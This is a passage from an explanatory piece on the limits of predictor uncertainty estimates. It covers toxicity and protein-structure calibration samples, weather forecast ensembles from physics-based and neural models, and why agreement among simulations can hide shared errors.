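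Knowing the right answers for a few of the new cases helps a great deal. Testing 100 of the new molecules for toxicity would usually be enough to tell 12% from 23%. For protein complexes, about 30 known structures were enough to correct the confidence scores. But the sample has to come from the cases people will use the predictor on, and each answer may take a laboratory weeks of work.

### Do simulation ensembles escape the limit?

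Garg and colleagues' theorem does not depend on how a predictor works, so it applies equally to a simulation that forecasts whether a temperature record will be broken. The spread of a simulation ensemble also leaves out any error that all its members share. If ECMWF's 50 forecasts were exchangeable with the real weather, the real temperature would be higher than all of them on about one day in 51. A shared error breaks this exchangeability, and forecasters discover it by comparing past forecasts with what happened, as they do for a neural network.

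Forecasters usually build a weather ensemble by varying the starting state, which does not reveal faults in the model. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles from three neural networks that forecast weather, disturbing the starting data in four ways. The choice of network affected the quality of the ensemble more than the choice of disturbance did, which suggests that much of the error lay in the networks. These improvised ensembles were also less skilful than ECMWF's physics-based one, but an ensemble that varied only a simulation's starting state would likewise miss faults in the simulation.

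Comparing several independent simulations helps detect errors, but the simulations may share approximations. Every standard simulation of the gas around our galaxy's black hole disagreed with at least one observation, and agreement among them would not have revealed this.

Simulations do have two advantages. Their equations allow checks that need no observations, such as refining the grid or measuring the residual, and physics provides some of the assumptions that the theorem requires. If the laws of motion are the same in a warmer climate, they restrict how the weather there can depend on the starting conditions, even for storms nobody has seen. Modellers can also run the simulation with several versions of each formula they doubt, and the spread of the results shows how much those doubts matter. But the spread includes only the doubts that someone thought to test. If every version of a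 cloud formula leaves out a process that becomes important at higher temperatures, the runs could agree closely and all be wrong.
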